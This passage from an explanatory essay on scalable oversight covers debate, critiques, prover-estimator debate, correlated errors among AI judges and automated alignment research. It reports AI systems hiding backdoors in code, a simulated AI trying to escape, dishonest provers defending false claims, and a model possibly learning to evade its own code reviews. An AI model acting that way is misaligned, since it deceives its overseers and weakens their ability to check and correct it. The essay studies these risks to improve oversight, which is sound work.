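| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Even the rate for debate is low, since a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time. The trend in debate was more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

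These estimates are a poor guide to how well a person with a critic would do. The guards were models with no training for oversight, and the ability scores came from a chatbot ranking. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The study still gives a way to measure how oversight changes with ability.

### Flaws a model cannot put into words

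A model trained on millions of software changes might learn to recognise those that lead to failures without being able to name the fault. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses this possibility. Some of a model's knowledge may come from statistical patterns, or from concepts with no short description in ordinary language. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that critiques can't reveal flaws recognised this way and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. Researchers call getting this knowledge out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge".

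One response is to look for the knowledge in the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. One method does this without human labels by searching for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as a signal for truth should. Google DeepMind notes that later research found many other signals that also do this but are unrelated to truth. Probes can also learn from human labels, but it is unclear how well these probes work on questions that people can't answer.

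A probe or a discriminator also gives a person no reasoning to examine. Saunders and colleagues warn that developers who train models only on results will have little idea how those models will behave in new situations. When the real results take years to appear, developers will be tempted to use something easier to measure instead. Critiques are therefore worth improving even if a discriminator seems more accurate today.

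### Arguments with a false step nobody can find

A critic may recognize that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw in the argument. Suppose a model supports a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, and neither the model nor the critic can identify that step. Each step then looks 99% likely to be true. A critic that has to challenge one step can only guess, and will pick the false one 1% of the time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

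One solution is to make the author write out the full argument in enough detail that a person can judge any part of it. For code, this would mean documentation that explains why every piece works and answers every plausible objection in advance. This approach loses debate's main advantage, which is that most of the argument never has to be written.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different procedure, prover-estimator debate:

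1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of these is to be true.
3. The prover picks an estimate that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until a person can judge the dispute.

The estimator can give low probabilities to many steps without finding the false one, and the prover then has to show that a particular estimate is too low. A prover that doesn't know which steps are true can't do this reliably. In code review, the estimator could say that a complicated section probably contains a bug without identifying one, and the author would have to provide tests showing that the section works.

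This makes it harder to defend some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the chance that all are true to 37%. The procedure rejects arguments this fragile, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from obfuscated ones. An honest prover can win if it finds a "stable" way to break up the claim, meaning one where small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

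Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. They corrected the main theorem after an earlier version defined stability wrongly, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The result advances the earlier theory, but it applies to an idealised game and doesn't show that trained models would play this way or that people would judge the final disputes correctly.

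### Critiques that are no easier to judge

Breaking up a question doesn't always produce easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answers to complex economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

Splitting an argument into parts that are easier to judge can still produce an unreliable overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and the overall verdicts were unreliable.

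Human mistakes also limit how many checks are useful. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake causes a true claim to fail. A true claim then has a 90% chance of passing five checks, but only a 67% chance of passing 20. Each added check makes false claims less likely to pass, but it does the same to true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still be better than one large one if they are enough easier to make up for the extra chances of error. They have not measured whether this is true of people.

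### Blind spots shared by author and critic

A critic can't point out a mistake that it would also make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk by comparing 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the measure corrects for this. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

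Models acting as judges also gave better marks to models that resembled them. In one comparison, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges tended to mark similar models more favourably, even after allowing for accuracy.

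Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors.

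An obvious remedy is to choose a critic from another model family. But in November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reported that this makes little difference to how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

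The researchers used probes to read the models' verdicts. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that change would lower the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower that share to 4.2%. The measured share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Making a critic more accurate is therefore likely to help more than choosing one from a different family.

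Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that gets both wrong is still consistent, so the test misses its mistakes.

These studies measured verdicts, and a critic that has to look for specific flaws may do better. CriticGPT caught many bugs that a discriminator had confidently missed. Still, OpenAI faces this risk in practice, because its Codex writes code and reviews it with the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own reviews, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

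### Questions on which experts disagree

Some questions remain open even after a valid critique. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do safety research. They consider how people would decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. One question might be how much people can learn about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving one. A critic could rightly object that the two models differ, and experts could still disagree about how much the difference matters.

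Methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling depend on people being able to judge correctly once a question is small enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to remain matters of judgement. They think breaking up a problem can still help if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they are unsure how often this is true of safety research.

Combining the verdicts is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of safety rises to 99.9%. If they all rest on the same assumption and count as only one piece of evidence, it rises to just 67%. An evaluator who treated these papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper survived criticism on its own. A critic might point out the shared assumption, but someone would still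 have to decide how much to discount the evidence.

Science has often corrected such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on this process when one wrong decision could release a dangerous system. They also expect AI-written research to contain errors that are unusually hard for people to spot, because training for human approval removes the ones that people notice.

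### The case for continuing

In its 2025 safety approach, Google DeepMind accepts several of these objections but still builds on the idea behind critiques. It treats debate as the natural next step when raters can't tell whether a critique is accurate, and plans to focus most of its human oversight work on debate. One reason is that researchers can study the rules of debate mathematically before superhuman systems exist, as the work on obfuscated arguments shows. Another is that they can already test parts of the method with language models.

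The main alternative to debate is to train a model on questions that people can judge and rely on it to behave well on harder ones. Google DeepMind is less hopeful about this approach, because nobody understands well enough how training carries over to new tasks. This is a reasonable argument for research on debate, but it doesn't show that debate will work, since both methods are unproven.

Later that year, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification on realistic tasks, and that debate had helped mainly when the debaters could see information hidden from the judge. The results Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 are more encouraging because their judges could see the whole problem. But the researchers treat any benefit on tasks less clear-cut than code and logic puzzles as a hypothesis.

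A better test is difficult to design because nobody can yet study people overseeing a system that surpasses them in every relevant way. A judge who is denied some information can still reason as well as before, and a much weaker model used as the judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts work that normally only specialists can assess, then scoring them against the specialists' verdicts. Another option is to use research problems that people have solved since the model's training data ends. Either method could show whether a critic helps people recognise flaws they could not have found themselves.
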